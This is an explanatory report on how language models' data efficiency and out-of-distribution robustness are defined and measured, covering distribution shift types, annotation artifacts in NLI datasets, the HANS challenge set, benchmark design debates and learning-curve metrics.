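# Measuring data efficiency and out-of-distribution robustness of language models

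## What do data efficiency and out-of-distribution robustness mean for a language model?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers compare these models mostly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Those scores barely reflect two properties that matter a good deal in use. Data efficiency, which many papers call sample efficiency, is how little data a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Out-of-distribution robustness is how well a model performs and behaves on inputs that differ from its training data.

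The two definitions don't specify what kind of data they refer to, or what data must differ from to count as out-of-distribution. The answers depend on how a language model learns and on what statisticians mean by a distribution.

### Three places where data comes in

Training starts with pretraining on a huge amount of general text. The network predicts the next word of a passage, or a word that its developers have blanked out. After each round of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the right word a little more probable. The text itself supplies the answers, so nobody has to label it. The natural unit of data is the word. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, pieced together how much text some well-known models were trained on. BERT, which Google published in October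 2018, was trained on about 3.3 billion words, and Google's T5, published a year later, on about 130 billion. Pretraining corpora have become much larger since.

Fine-tuning further adjusts a pretrained network's weights using examples of one task. Each example pairs an input with the correct output, such as a contract clause and its legal category. A person usually has to label each example, which takes time, so data is measured in labelled examples. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, define data efficiency at this stage as the number of labelled examples needed to reach a desired performance. They fine-tuned one fairly small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 30 tasks, with training sets of 50 to 5,000 examples. On some tasks accuracy jumped with the first 50 examples, while on others it hardly moved until the training set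 passed some threshold, and the model needed thousands. Je and Raffel hold the model fixed and treat the number as a property of the task, but it also depends on the model, so researchers can hold the task fixed and use the number to compare models.

In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights. The user puts an instruction or a few worked examples in the model's input, and the model continues from there. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a long survey of the field, treats this as a way of adapting a model to new tasks without expensive retraining. Data efficiency is then measured by the number of examples in the prompt. It can also be measured by the number of actions. When a model plays an unfamiliar game, its input accumulates a record of what each move did, and data efficiency is how few moves it needs before it starts playing well.

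A model can be data-efficient at one of these stages and inefficient at another. One that learns a task from 50 labelled examples may have been pretrained on a hundred billion words. The pretraining helps explain why it needs so few examples, since fine-tuning a pretrained model can take orders of magnitude less task data than training a network on the task from scratch. A claim that a model is data-efficient is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the stage, the unit of data and the level of performance to reach.

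### Training sets, test sets and the i.i.d. assumption

A network can memorise its training examples, so a good score on those proves little. Researchers therefore usually shuffle a single dataset, train on most of it (the training set) and test on the rest (the test set). In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 449 papers on how language systems cope with new data. They write that for decades, researchers commonly required only that the training and test data be different.

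The random split relies on the assumption that the examples are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. The distribution is the process that generates examples, some kinds often and some rarely. "Identically distributed" means that every example, in training and test alike, comes from the same process. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives the example of car photographs, which meet this condition if they come from a short period but not if they span several decades, because the cars changed. "Independent" means that one draw doesn't affect the next. A dataset with ten near-copies of the same news story breaks that condition, and shuffling will probably put some copies on each side of the split.

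When both conditions hold, the error rate on the test set is an unbiased estimate of the error rate on further examples from the same process. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) explain why this assumption matters so much in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. A model learns correlations, and it may be unable to distinguish those that reflect the task from those that reflect how the data was gathered. This doesn't lower the score on an i.i.d. test, because every correlation in the training set recurs in the test set with the same characteristics. Accidental correlations therefore help the model score well too, which is a common complaint about crowdsourced benchmarks in particular. The score is a reliable predictor of performance only on more data of the same kind.

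*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had blood from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students instead. A classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, but it could do so by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, which had nothing to do with the disease. A random split would not have exposed the problem, because the training and test sets would contain students and patients in the same proportions. The near-perfect score would not show how well the classifier detects the disease in a clinic, where the healthy men are also old.

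### Three ways for a distribution to shift

The distribution p(x, y) is the probability that the process generates an input x paired with the correct output, or label, y. In the standard definition, given in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), test data is in-distribution (ID) if p(x, y) is the same in training and test, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs. This difference is called distribution shift.

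That covers everything from a new bit of slang to a new language, so researchers break it down with an elementary identity of probability:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) sorts distribution shifts by whether they change p(y | x), the probability of a label given a text, or p(x | y), the probability of a text given its label.

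In **covariate shift**, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones and then runs it on product reviews. The texts now discuss battery life instead of plots, but the rule for what counts as favourable has changed little, if at all. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) pairs IMDb film reviews with customer reviews as its natural covariate shift for text. Michel's example is a translation system that learned mostly from news articles and then has to translate social media comments.

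In **label shift**, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. Take a shop that sorts incoming messages into complaints and everything else. Say the word "refund" occurs in 40% of complaints and 5% of other messages. In a normal month complaints make up a tenth of the post, and a message containing "refund" is a complaint 47% of the time. Then the shop ships a faulty product and complaints rise to half of the post. Customers write just as they always did, yet a message with "refund" in it is now a complaint 89% of the time. A classifier with the old proportions built into it will miss a lot of complaints. (As the arithmetic shows, p(y | x) has moved as well, but only because the mix changed. What counts as a complaint is the same as before.)

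In **concept shift**, p(y | x) changes because the right answer to the same text is different. In the pure case, p(x) stays the same. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software but praise in a review of mascara. The right answer can also change over time. *Dive into Deep Learning* mentions job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* mentions the question of which team Lionel Messi plays for, whose answer changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. Michel gives a harder case, in which some slurs are abuse from an outsider but ordinary speech within the group that reclaimed them. Even human annotators struggle to label these without knowing who is speaking.

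Concept shift often results from missing context. Stating in the input that the review is about mascara removes the contradiction, leaving either a covariate shift or no shift.

The names for these shifts vary more between papers than the formulas do. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for what this report calls concept shift, and Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift", so readers may need to check which factor a paper lets vary. Real shifts also rarely involve only one kind of shift. Even the move from film reviews to product reviews, the stock example of covariate shift, includes some concept shift, because "unpredictable" is praise for a thriller but a serious criticism of a car's brakes.

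### Out of which distribution?

By definition, a test is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to some body of training data, and a language model has at least two of those. For example, if a model's pretraining data includes thousands of film reviews from the web and its developer then fine-tunes it on product reviews, a test made of film reviews is OOD with respect to the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data. If the developer fine-tunes it on film reviews instead, the same test is in-distribution at both stages. Hupkes and colleagues therefore ask researchers to record the "locus" of a shift, meaning whether it lies between fine-tuning data and test data, between pretraining and fine-tuning data, between pretraining and test data, or in several of these places at once.

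Whether an input is out of distribution depends on what the model was trained on. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of GPT-4-written stories that should contain no typos, and then tests it on stories with typos added. Misspelt words are entirely out of distribution for that model, though they would be routine for one trained on a few million forum posts. The paper uses this small setting because it is hard to say what would be truly out of distribution for a model pretrained on an enormous amount of text. A test item can also be out of distribution relative to the examples in the prompt. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports that in-context learning in models that handle both images and text is vulnerable when those examples come from a different domain than the test item.

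Robustness also has to be defined for a specific shift because no model can be robust to shift in general. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an example in which the photographs stay the same, but every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. This change can't be detected from the inputs, so learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the training and test distributions are related. A model can still be robust to a particular shift, such as one to product reviews, text with typos, or next year's news.

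### Two models and two measurements

Suppose a developer fine-tunes two models, A and B, on film reviews and tests each on further film reviews (ID) and on product reviews (OOD). Model A reaches 80% ID accuracy after 200 labelled examples, when its OOD accuracy is 60%. Model B needs 2,000 examples to reach 80% ID accuracy, but its OOD accuracy is then 70%. A is ten times as data-efficient, while B is more robust because its OOD accuracy is ten percentage points higher at the same ID accuracy. A benchmark that reports only the ID accuracy of these two fine-tuned models would give them the same score.

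The example fixes ID accuracy at 80% because *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines both properties at equal ID performance. The model that reaches that performance with fewer examples is more sample-efficient, and the model with the higher OOD score is more robust. Improving a model's ID accuracy usually improves its OOD accuracy too, so without this matching, a model could appear more robust only because it was more accurate overall. OOD performance beyond what ID performance predicts is called effective robustness. Two models seldom have exactly the same ID accuracy, so Liu and colleagues train each on samples of different sizes and interpolate between the results.

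In the diagram that Liu and colleagues use to explain their measures, one model is both more data-efficient and more robust, but the definitions don't require this. A model that has seen few labelled examples has had less chance to learn their quirks, since it cannot learn a false association between a label and a word that never occurs in them. That would make A likely to be more robust under distribution shift. But A may also have learned quickly because it found a shortcut that works only on film reviews, while B was slowly learning something that carries over to other data. Telling these cases apart requires measuring both data efficiency and robustness, and only experiments can show which is common.

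### What each property is good for

A hospital with 300 labelled records can use model A but not model B, which will not reach 80% with so few examples. Such small datasets are common in specialised work. Je and Raffel studied 30 tasks, including some in law, medicine and finance. They write that nobody knows beforehand how many examples such a task will need, so teams repeat costly rounds of labelling and retraining until the model is good enough.

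The shortage is worse for languages that few people write, because it begins at pretraining. A developer who can pay for another thousand labelled contracts still cannot easily buy a billion words of such a language. Hupkes and colleagues point out that most recent breakthroughs rely on quantities of data that do not exist for the vast majority of the world's languages. Linzen observes that far fewer languages would count as "low-resource" if language systems learned as efficiently as the children of the Tsimane, a people in Bolivia whose adults speak to small children far less than highly educated American families do.

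Robustness matters when a model is used in conditions that differ from those it was tested in. Michel cites a translation system that turned "good morning" into "attack them" because of a difference in dialect. Sometimes the inputs change in response to the model, as when spammers study a filter and write messages unlike any it has processed. Developers can't build a test set that covers all these cases in advance. Users may also get no warning of an error because, according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, models often fail to detect that an input is unfamiliar and give a wrong answer with high confidence.

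## Why can a model score well on a crowdsourced benchmark without having learned the task?

By 2020, language models scored higher than human annotators on several language-understanding benchmarks. Yet a model with a high score could still predict that "the detective followed the suspect" implies "the suspect followed the detective." Linzen attributed much of this mismatch to the standard way of evaluating models and named it Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed (PAID) evaluation.

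In PAID, a developer pretrains a network to predict words, using a corpus of any size, and then fine-tunes it on the training set for a classification task. The developer tests the network on items from the same distribution as that training set, usually the held-out part of one shuffled dataset. A leaderboard ranks models by their average score across several such tasks.

One of Linzen's two criticisms is that models are ranked without regard to how much pretraining data they used. Pretraining corpora grew fortyfold in a year, from BERT's to T5's, with XLNet's (about 13 billion words) and RoBERTa's (about 28 billion) in between. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, T5 averaged 88.9%, more than 20 points above BERT and just short of untrained human annotators (89.8%). Linzen attributes the jump mainly to scale, since the two networks have the same basic design and similar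 training objectives. A different network that learned a great deal from 50 million words would rank far below T5, and the ranking would not show its data efficiency.

The other complaint is that the test set shares the quirks of the training set, so a model scores higher by learning them. This problem is independent of the first, because a leaderboard could require every model to use the same pretraining corpus and still have a test set with these quirks.

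### From a worker's habit to a model's rule

Most of the evidence about quirks comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or is neutral to it. Two popular NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI, contain about 550,000 and 425,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers, hired online and paid by the item, wrote the hypotheses. A worker saw a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true.

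Crowd workers who write hundreds of sentences for a dataset look for quick ways to do it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) shows three of these shortcuts for one SNLI premise, about a woman who sells bamboo sticks and is talking to two men on a loading dock. For the true sentence, the worker made the details vaguer (there are at least three people on the dock). For the neutral one, the worker made up a motive (she sells the sticks to provide for her family). For the false one, the worker negated something (she is *not* taking money for her sticks).

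The instructions may have encouraged some of these patterns. In SNLI's guidelines, workers saw a premise about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment in the finished dataset. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many photographs showed dogs. Length was also informative, since half of all hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral.

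Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts. Suppose, for illustration, that the three labels are equally common and that workers use "not" in 10% of the contradictions they write but in only 1% of the entailed sentences and 1% of the neutral ones. Then 10 of every 12 hypotheses containing "not", or 83%, are contradictions. During fine-tuning, the model learns to raise the probability of "contradiction" whenever "not" appears, because doing so reduces its errors. A random split puts the same mixture into the test set, so the rule also raises the test score. But the rule has little to do with inference. As Linzen points out, "the man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping".

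### Answering without the premise

If artifacts matter, a classifier should be able to predict labels without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the same baseline.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test with a neural network on ten NLI datasets, and it beat the most-common-label baseline on six. The largest gains, in proportion to the baseline, were on the two datasets whose hypotheses crowd workers had written freely, SNLI (69.0% accuracy) and MNLI (55.5%). But crowd writing can't be the whole explanation, because the hypothesis-only network scored 86.6% on another of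 the six, which was generated by filling templates from existing linguistic annotations. The best published result for any system on that dataset was 80.6%.

These numbers show that a model *could* score well by using artifacts. To test whether the leading models did so, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" items, which their premise-blind classifier had got right, and "hard" items, which it had got wrong. The best of three strong models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On MNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The headline scores were therefore inflated. But a model that relied only on the same artifacts would have scored close to zero on the hard items, so these models must also have been getting a good deal out of the premise.

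Replacing the crowd workers with a language model doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers that never see the premise also do well on NLI data written by language models. A classifier trained on one language model's sentences did much better on those of other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' writing shares some patterns. Dataset builders now often check for artifacts before release. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports how well word overlap alone predicts the label. Filtering lowered the F1 score of that prediction from 57% to 40% on the hard version of the dataset.

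### Learning who wrote the question

Workers also have individual habits, and a few workers usually write most of a dataset. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied MNLI and two question-answering datasets, OpenBookQA (5,457 questions by 84 workers) and CommonsenseQA (11,096 questions by 132 workers).

Adding the ID of the worker who wrote each example to the input raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4%, but the gain on CommonsenseQA could have been chance. When BERT was then trained to predict the worker from the text alone, it identified the busiest CommonsenseQA workers easily but the MNLI workers poorly.

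In the most important experiment, Geva and colleagues put every question by certain workers in the test set and none in the training set. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size, for all five groups of workers they tried. Each group had only about 45 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are noisy. On CommonsenseQA and MNLI, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others.

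To check whether some workers simply write harder questions, Geva and colleagues took the most prolific workers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each one's questions back into the training set. On the two question-answering datasets, accuracy on that worker's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, which wouldn't happen if the questions were just hard. On MNLI, accuracy barely moved, probably in part because the dataset is far larger and its work is spread more evenly across workers. They recommend that no worker contribute to both the training set and the test set.

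### HANS, a test built to break shortcuts

Single words are the simplest kind of shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts based on sentence structure and built a challenge set, a test that a model will fail if it relies on a particular shortcut. They called it HANS, for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. It targets three rules of thumb, each a special case of the one above it in this table:

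| Rule of thumb | Premise and hypothesis for which it fails | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: a premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
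| Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

Training on MNLI encourages a model to adopt these rules. In 2,419 of its 392,702 training pairs, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and the answer is "entailment" for 2,158 of them. A model that always answers "entailment" on such pairs is right 89% of the time, and its mistakes lower its accuracy on the whole dataset by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Accuracy on a test set with the same mixture can't reveal a fault that small.

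The rare cases in which a rule gives the wrong answer make up half of HANS. For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. They used only plausible combinations of nouns and verbs, and only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so that a model couldn't fail merely because a verb was unfamiliar. HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into "non-entailment", so random guessing gets 50%.

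BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on the MNLI test set. It did far worse than guessing on the HANS pairs where the rules give the wrong answer, and scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped. Three older networks did even worse on most of the test. HANS is somewhat hard for people too, with crowd workers getting 76% right and three linguists 97%. But the workers did equally well whether or not the answer was "entailment", so they weren't using the rules BERT seemed to use.

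McCoy and colleagues tested whether BERT was incapable of handling such sentences or had failed because MNLI hadn't required it to learn how. They added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of its original size, and retrained. BERT then scored essentially 100% on HANS, with no loss on MNLI. This suggests the original training data was the problem, although part of what BERT had learned was the templates themselves. When the researchers left some templates out of training, BERT handled a few of the missing ones well and others terribly. Without any training examples of passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, it got every such sentence wrong, probably because all the passives it had seen were labeled "non-entailment" and it had learned to use the passive as a new shortcut.

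### One hundred copies of BERT

The 16% in the table comes from one fine-tuned model. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of the network. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On the HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads, they scored between 5% and 55%, averaging 28%. On pairs with swapped subjects and objects, they scored between 0% and 66%.

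A developer who looked only at the i.i.d. score would have had no basis for choosing between these models. The spread partly reflects different kinds of solution, not only noise. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work that sorts the 100 models into a group that made some use of syntax and a group that treated sentences much like bags of words. The two groups' weights lie in separate low-error regions, so fine-tuning reached one or the other largely by chance. Even the models that used syntax learned only part of the task. None of the 100 got more than 14% of the misleading subsequence pairs right, or more than 24% of the misleading constituent pairs.

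### Should a single word ever give away the answer?

All this work treats some correlations as illegitimate, and it isn't obvious where to draw the line. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, draw it in a radical place. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. With two labels, that means

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5

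for every word xᵢ. The meaning of a sentence comes from how its words combine, so a model that gains from one word alone is using something other than an understanding of the sentence. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

They then show why people are so unlikely to produce data that meets it. Suppose "amazing" belongs equally often in favourable and unfavourable film reviews, as in "it's amazing that anyone sat through this". The person who collects the reviews finds the unfavourable uses odd and discards each of them with probability r. For every favourable review with the word, only 1 − r unfavourable ones survive, and so

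p(favourable | "amazing") = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.2, the word predicts a favourable review 56% of the time. Collecting more reviews in the same way reduces the random error around that figure but doesn't change the figure itself.

In fact a bigger dataset has more detectable artifacts. The usual test statistic for a proportion p̂ among n examples is

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

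A proportion of 56% gives z ≈ 1.1 if the word occurs 100 times, which could easily be chance, but z ≈ 11 if it occurs 10,000 times. Gardner and colleagues applied a version of this test to SNLI, with a baseline of one third for its three labels, and found a very large number of skewed words. Even ordinary words like "to" and "for" lean towards "neutral", presumably because workers wrote many neutral sentences by adding a purpose.

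Models also learn these slight associations between words and labels. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. On average, the model assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when given the words most skewed towards that label than when given the least skewed ones. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

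Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" occurs mostly in favourable reviews, and say that someone who just wants to classify film reviews should use this pattern. Their condition is meant for tests of whether a machine understands how language expresses an opinion. They regard the difference between ordinary data and their ideal data as a covariate shift, since only the mix of texts changes.

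### How newer models do on HANS

The BERT results are old but easy to reproduce. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI in the standard way and got 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS. Its own training method raised the HANS score to 63.8% and lowered the MNLI score by about one point.

Larger models learn the task from a prompt. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, put eight SNLI examples in the prompts of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) and *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) give figures for two smaller models.

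| Model | How it learned the task | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fine-tuning on MNLI | 52% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Prompt with a few examples | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompt with eight examples | 87% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt with eight examples | 88% |

The prompts differ between papers, so small differences in score mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. The smallest model is near chance. Llama 3.1 8B still leans toward answering "entailment", as older models did, with 99% on pairs where that answer is correct and 42% on the others. The two largest models score higher than the crowd workers did. Both date from 2024, so HANS is probably no longer very useful for testing today's strongest models. It has also been public since 2019, so the models may have seen it in pretraining, a problem discussed in a later section.

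Word overlap can still mislead models that score well on HANS. Honda and Oka also tested GPT-4o on recognising paraphrases. When its prompt included examples from a dataset of ordinary question pairs, it got 84% right on more pairs of that kind. It got 65% on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning.

MNLI still seems to be partly solvable without doing the task. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted every noun from the test items, which should make most of them unanswerable, since "the doctor paid the actor" becomes "the paid the". GPT-4o kept 56% of its margin above chance, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. Artifacts such as negation or memorised test items could explain this, though in some pairs the remaining words may be enough to answer correctly without a shortcut. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool a model, the same three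 models kept only about a quarter of their margin.

### Is a harder test a better test?

Scores on i.i.d. tests still predict how often a classifier will be right on more text of the same kind, where the same shortcuts work. HANS is good for finding out what a model has learned, but BERT's score of 16% on the misleading overlap pairs doesn't estimate its accuracy on text that people actually write, where such pairs are rare.

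Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that the benchmarks were broken but reject the popular remedy of leaving i.i.d. testing behind. They set out four criteria for a benchmark:

- A good score should imply robust performance on the task, within the kind of text the benchmark covers.
- Its labels should be accurate and unambiguous.
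- It should be large or hard enough to detect real differences between models.
- It should expose harmful social biases and give developers no incentive to build biased models.

A test made of items that current models get wrong can fail all four. Any model that makes mistakes will do badly on a collection of its own mistakes, so its low score doesn't show whether the collection covers the task. If the builders keep only the items that one particular model gets wrong, they remove the items that test skills this model has mastered. A new model can then top the leaderboard by making different mistakes, even if it makes just as many, because the test has no items that would reveal them.

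Changing the distribution also doesn't fix bad labels or datasets that are too small. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that about 20% of the items in several NLI datasets are significantly ambiguous. For example, it's unclear whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". A few thousand good items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars.

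They disagree with Linzen most clearly about who should write the tests. They argue that experts tend to write items about phenomena researchers already study, which helps diagnose a known fault but skews a benchmark meant to cover a whole task. They would rather improve crowdsourcing, for instance by paying workers a bonus for avoiding overused words, and let experts fill the gaps. This seems right for a benchmark that ranks models. But the overlap shortcut barely lowered BERT's score on MNLI, and it took experts who specifically suspected it to find it. A cleaner random sample with equally few misleading pairs wouldn't have exposed it.

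Bowman and Dahl leave data efficiency aside altogether, so their argument doesn't touch Linzen's complaint about uncounted pretraining data.

### What became of Linzen's proposals

Linzen made several proposals for a second kind of leaderboard to be used alongside the existing ones. The first was to pretrain all models on a standard corpus, with separate rankings for models trained on smaller and smaller portions of it, including some under 100 million words, and to create matching corpora in several languages. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition with a fixed limit on training words, later did much of this. Leaderboards still compare the best-known commercial models without limiting their pretraining data.

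Another proposal was for experts to write controlled tests of how a system *ought* to perform a task that are hard to solve by shortcuts. Researchers have widely adopted this idea. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) lists challenging or adversarial test sets, including HANS, for five language tasks, though crowd workers helped make some of these sets.

Linzen also argued that nobody should fine-tune a model on the benchmark used to test it, since any dataset will have quirks that the model can learn during fine-tuning. The model should learn the task from separate data, preferably very little of it. This approach is now common, mainly because large models can do a task from an instruction or a handful of examples. Honda and Oka's HANS test, with its eight examples from SNLI, is close to what Linzen described. But the approach only works if the benchmark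 is also missing from the pretraining data, which is hard to guarantee when that data includes much of the web.

The last proposal was to report results separately for each task and linguistic phenomenon. GLUE, the forerunner of SuperGLUE, already did some of this in 2020, but Linzen complained that people paid attention only to the overall score. Papers on robustness now often give the breakdown, which can change the conclusion. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's 71% on HANS, which on its own suggests moderate success, combines scores of 99% and 42%.

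## How is learning from a few labelled examples measured?

Linzen wanted leaderboards to favour models that learn a task from very little data. A ranking of that kind starts from learning curves, which plot performance against the number of labelled examples. Researchers train the same model afresh on larger and larger samples and test it after each run. (They can also plot performance against the number of moves in an unfamiliar game, as the next section explains.)

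Learning curves often cross, and then it isn't obvious which model learns better. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (Yogatama et al., 2019) gives the example of a quick model that reaches 90% accuracy after a hundred examples and never improves, and a slow one that needs a million examples to reach 90% and levels off at 92%. A leaderboard based on final accuracy would rank the slow model first, though most people with a task to solve would want the quick one.

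Three common metrics summarize a learning curve as a single number that is better when a model learns early: the number of examples needed to reach a threshold, the area under the curve, and codelength. These metrics can rank the same models differently, and changing the settings can reverse the ranking under any one of them.

### Counting examples up to a threshold

The simplest measure applies the definition of data efficiency directly. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, define it as

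n(ε) = min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }

Here L(n) is the model's loss, a penalty for wrong or low-confidence predictions, averaged over the possible training samples of size n. The tolerance ε is the largest loss the user will accept. Accuracy works just as well in place of loss.

The result is a number of labels, which a user can convert directly into a cost. The measure ignores accuracy before and after the model reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the quick model in the example above is ten thousand times as data-efficient as the slow one, but it never reaches a threshold of 91%. Whitney and colleagues say the task should determine the threshold, as when an engineer knows that 80% accuracy per video frame is enough for an object detector.

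The number of examples a model needs to reach a given accuracy is an unreliable measure where the learning curve is nearly flat. Across Je and Raffel's 30 tasks, median accuracy rose only from 92.3% to 93.7% when they doubled the training set from 2,500 to 5,000 examples. Drawing a different random sample of the same size typically shifted a task's accuracy by about one point. The choice of sample can therefore determine whether a model reaches 93% with 2,500 examples or needs 5,000.

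### The area under the curve

The area under the curve is the average performance over all training-set sizes up to some maximum. Partial progress counts, and one unlucky training run does little damage. Je and Raffel first rescale accuracy so that 0 is the model's accuracy before fine-tuning and 1 is the best attainable. For the latter they use human accuracy, or the best accuracy they saw after fine-tuning if that was higher. With f(n) as the rescaled accuracy after n examples,

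AUC = (1/N) Σ f(n), summed from n = 0 to N = 5,000

As written, the formula weights every example equally, but Je and Raffel put the number of examples on a logarithmic scale in their experiments because accuracy changes most when there are few examples. The first 500 examples take up 10% of a linear axis that ends at 5,000, but 73% of a logarithmic one.

The choice between an ordinary and a logarithmic axis can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model reaches 60% of the attainable gain at 50 examples and stays there, while another learns nothing until it has 500 examples, then makes the whole gain at once. On an ordinary axis, the late learner ranks higher, with an area under the curve of 0.90 against 0.59. On a logarithmic axis, the early learner ranks higher, with 0.32 against 0.27.

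Rescaling can also give a less accurate model the larger area. For example, one model might start at 80% accuracy, reach 82% after 50 examples and end at 90%, while another starts at 40%, reaches 80% after 50 examples and also ends at 90%. After 50 examples, the first has made a fifth of its possible gain and the second four fifths. The second will therefore probably have the larger area, though it is not more accurate at any of these points. Je and Raffel avoid this problem by comparing tasks rather than models, but a related one remains. Their lowest area, 0.165, is for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Llama 3.1 8B already answered 85% of those correctly before fine-tuning, and the ceiling was 90%.

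### Predicting the area from 32 labels

The highest of the 30 areas was 0.770, for puzzles about the order of events. Accuracy before fine-tuning was a poor guide to a task's area, so Je and Raffel looked for a better one that needs only 32 labels:

1. Run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples and keep the tenth on which it is least confident in its own answer.
2. Label 32 of these, picked at random.
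3. For each one, compute the gradient, which is the direction in which training on that example alone would push the model's weights.
4. Compute the cosine of the angle between each pair of gradients and take the median. A value of 1 means that two examples push the weights the same way, and a negative value means that they conflict.
5. Convert the median to a predicted area with a linear equation fitted on other tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the area is about 0.31 plus 0.545 times the median.

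The reasoning is that if examples change the weights in the same direction, the model can learn from a few of them most of what it would learn from the rest. Je and Raffel leave the theory for later work. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.675 between the ranking of the 30 tasks by cosine and their ranking by measured area.

They report an error of 8.6% for the cosine method, meaning its predicted areas missed the true ones by 0.086 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average area for every task would miss by about 0.12, so the method is a real but modest improvement. Two simpler predictors, based on the size of the gradients and on the model's confidence, missed by 0.13, which is no better than predicting the average.

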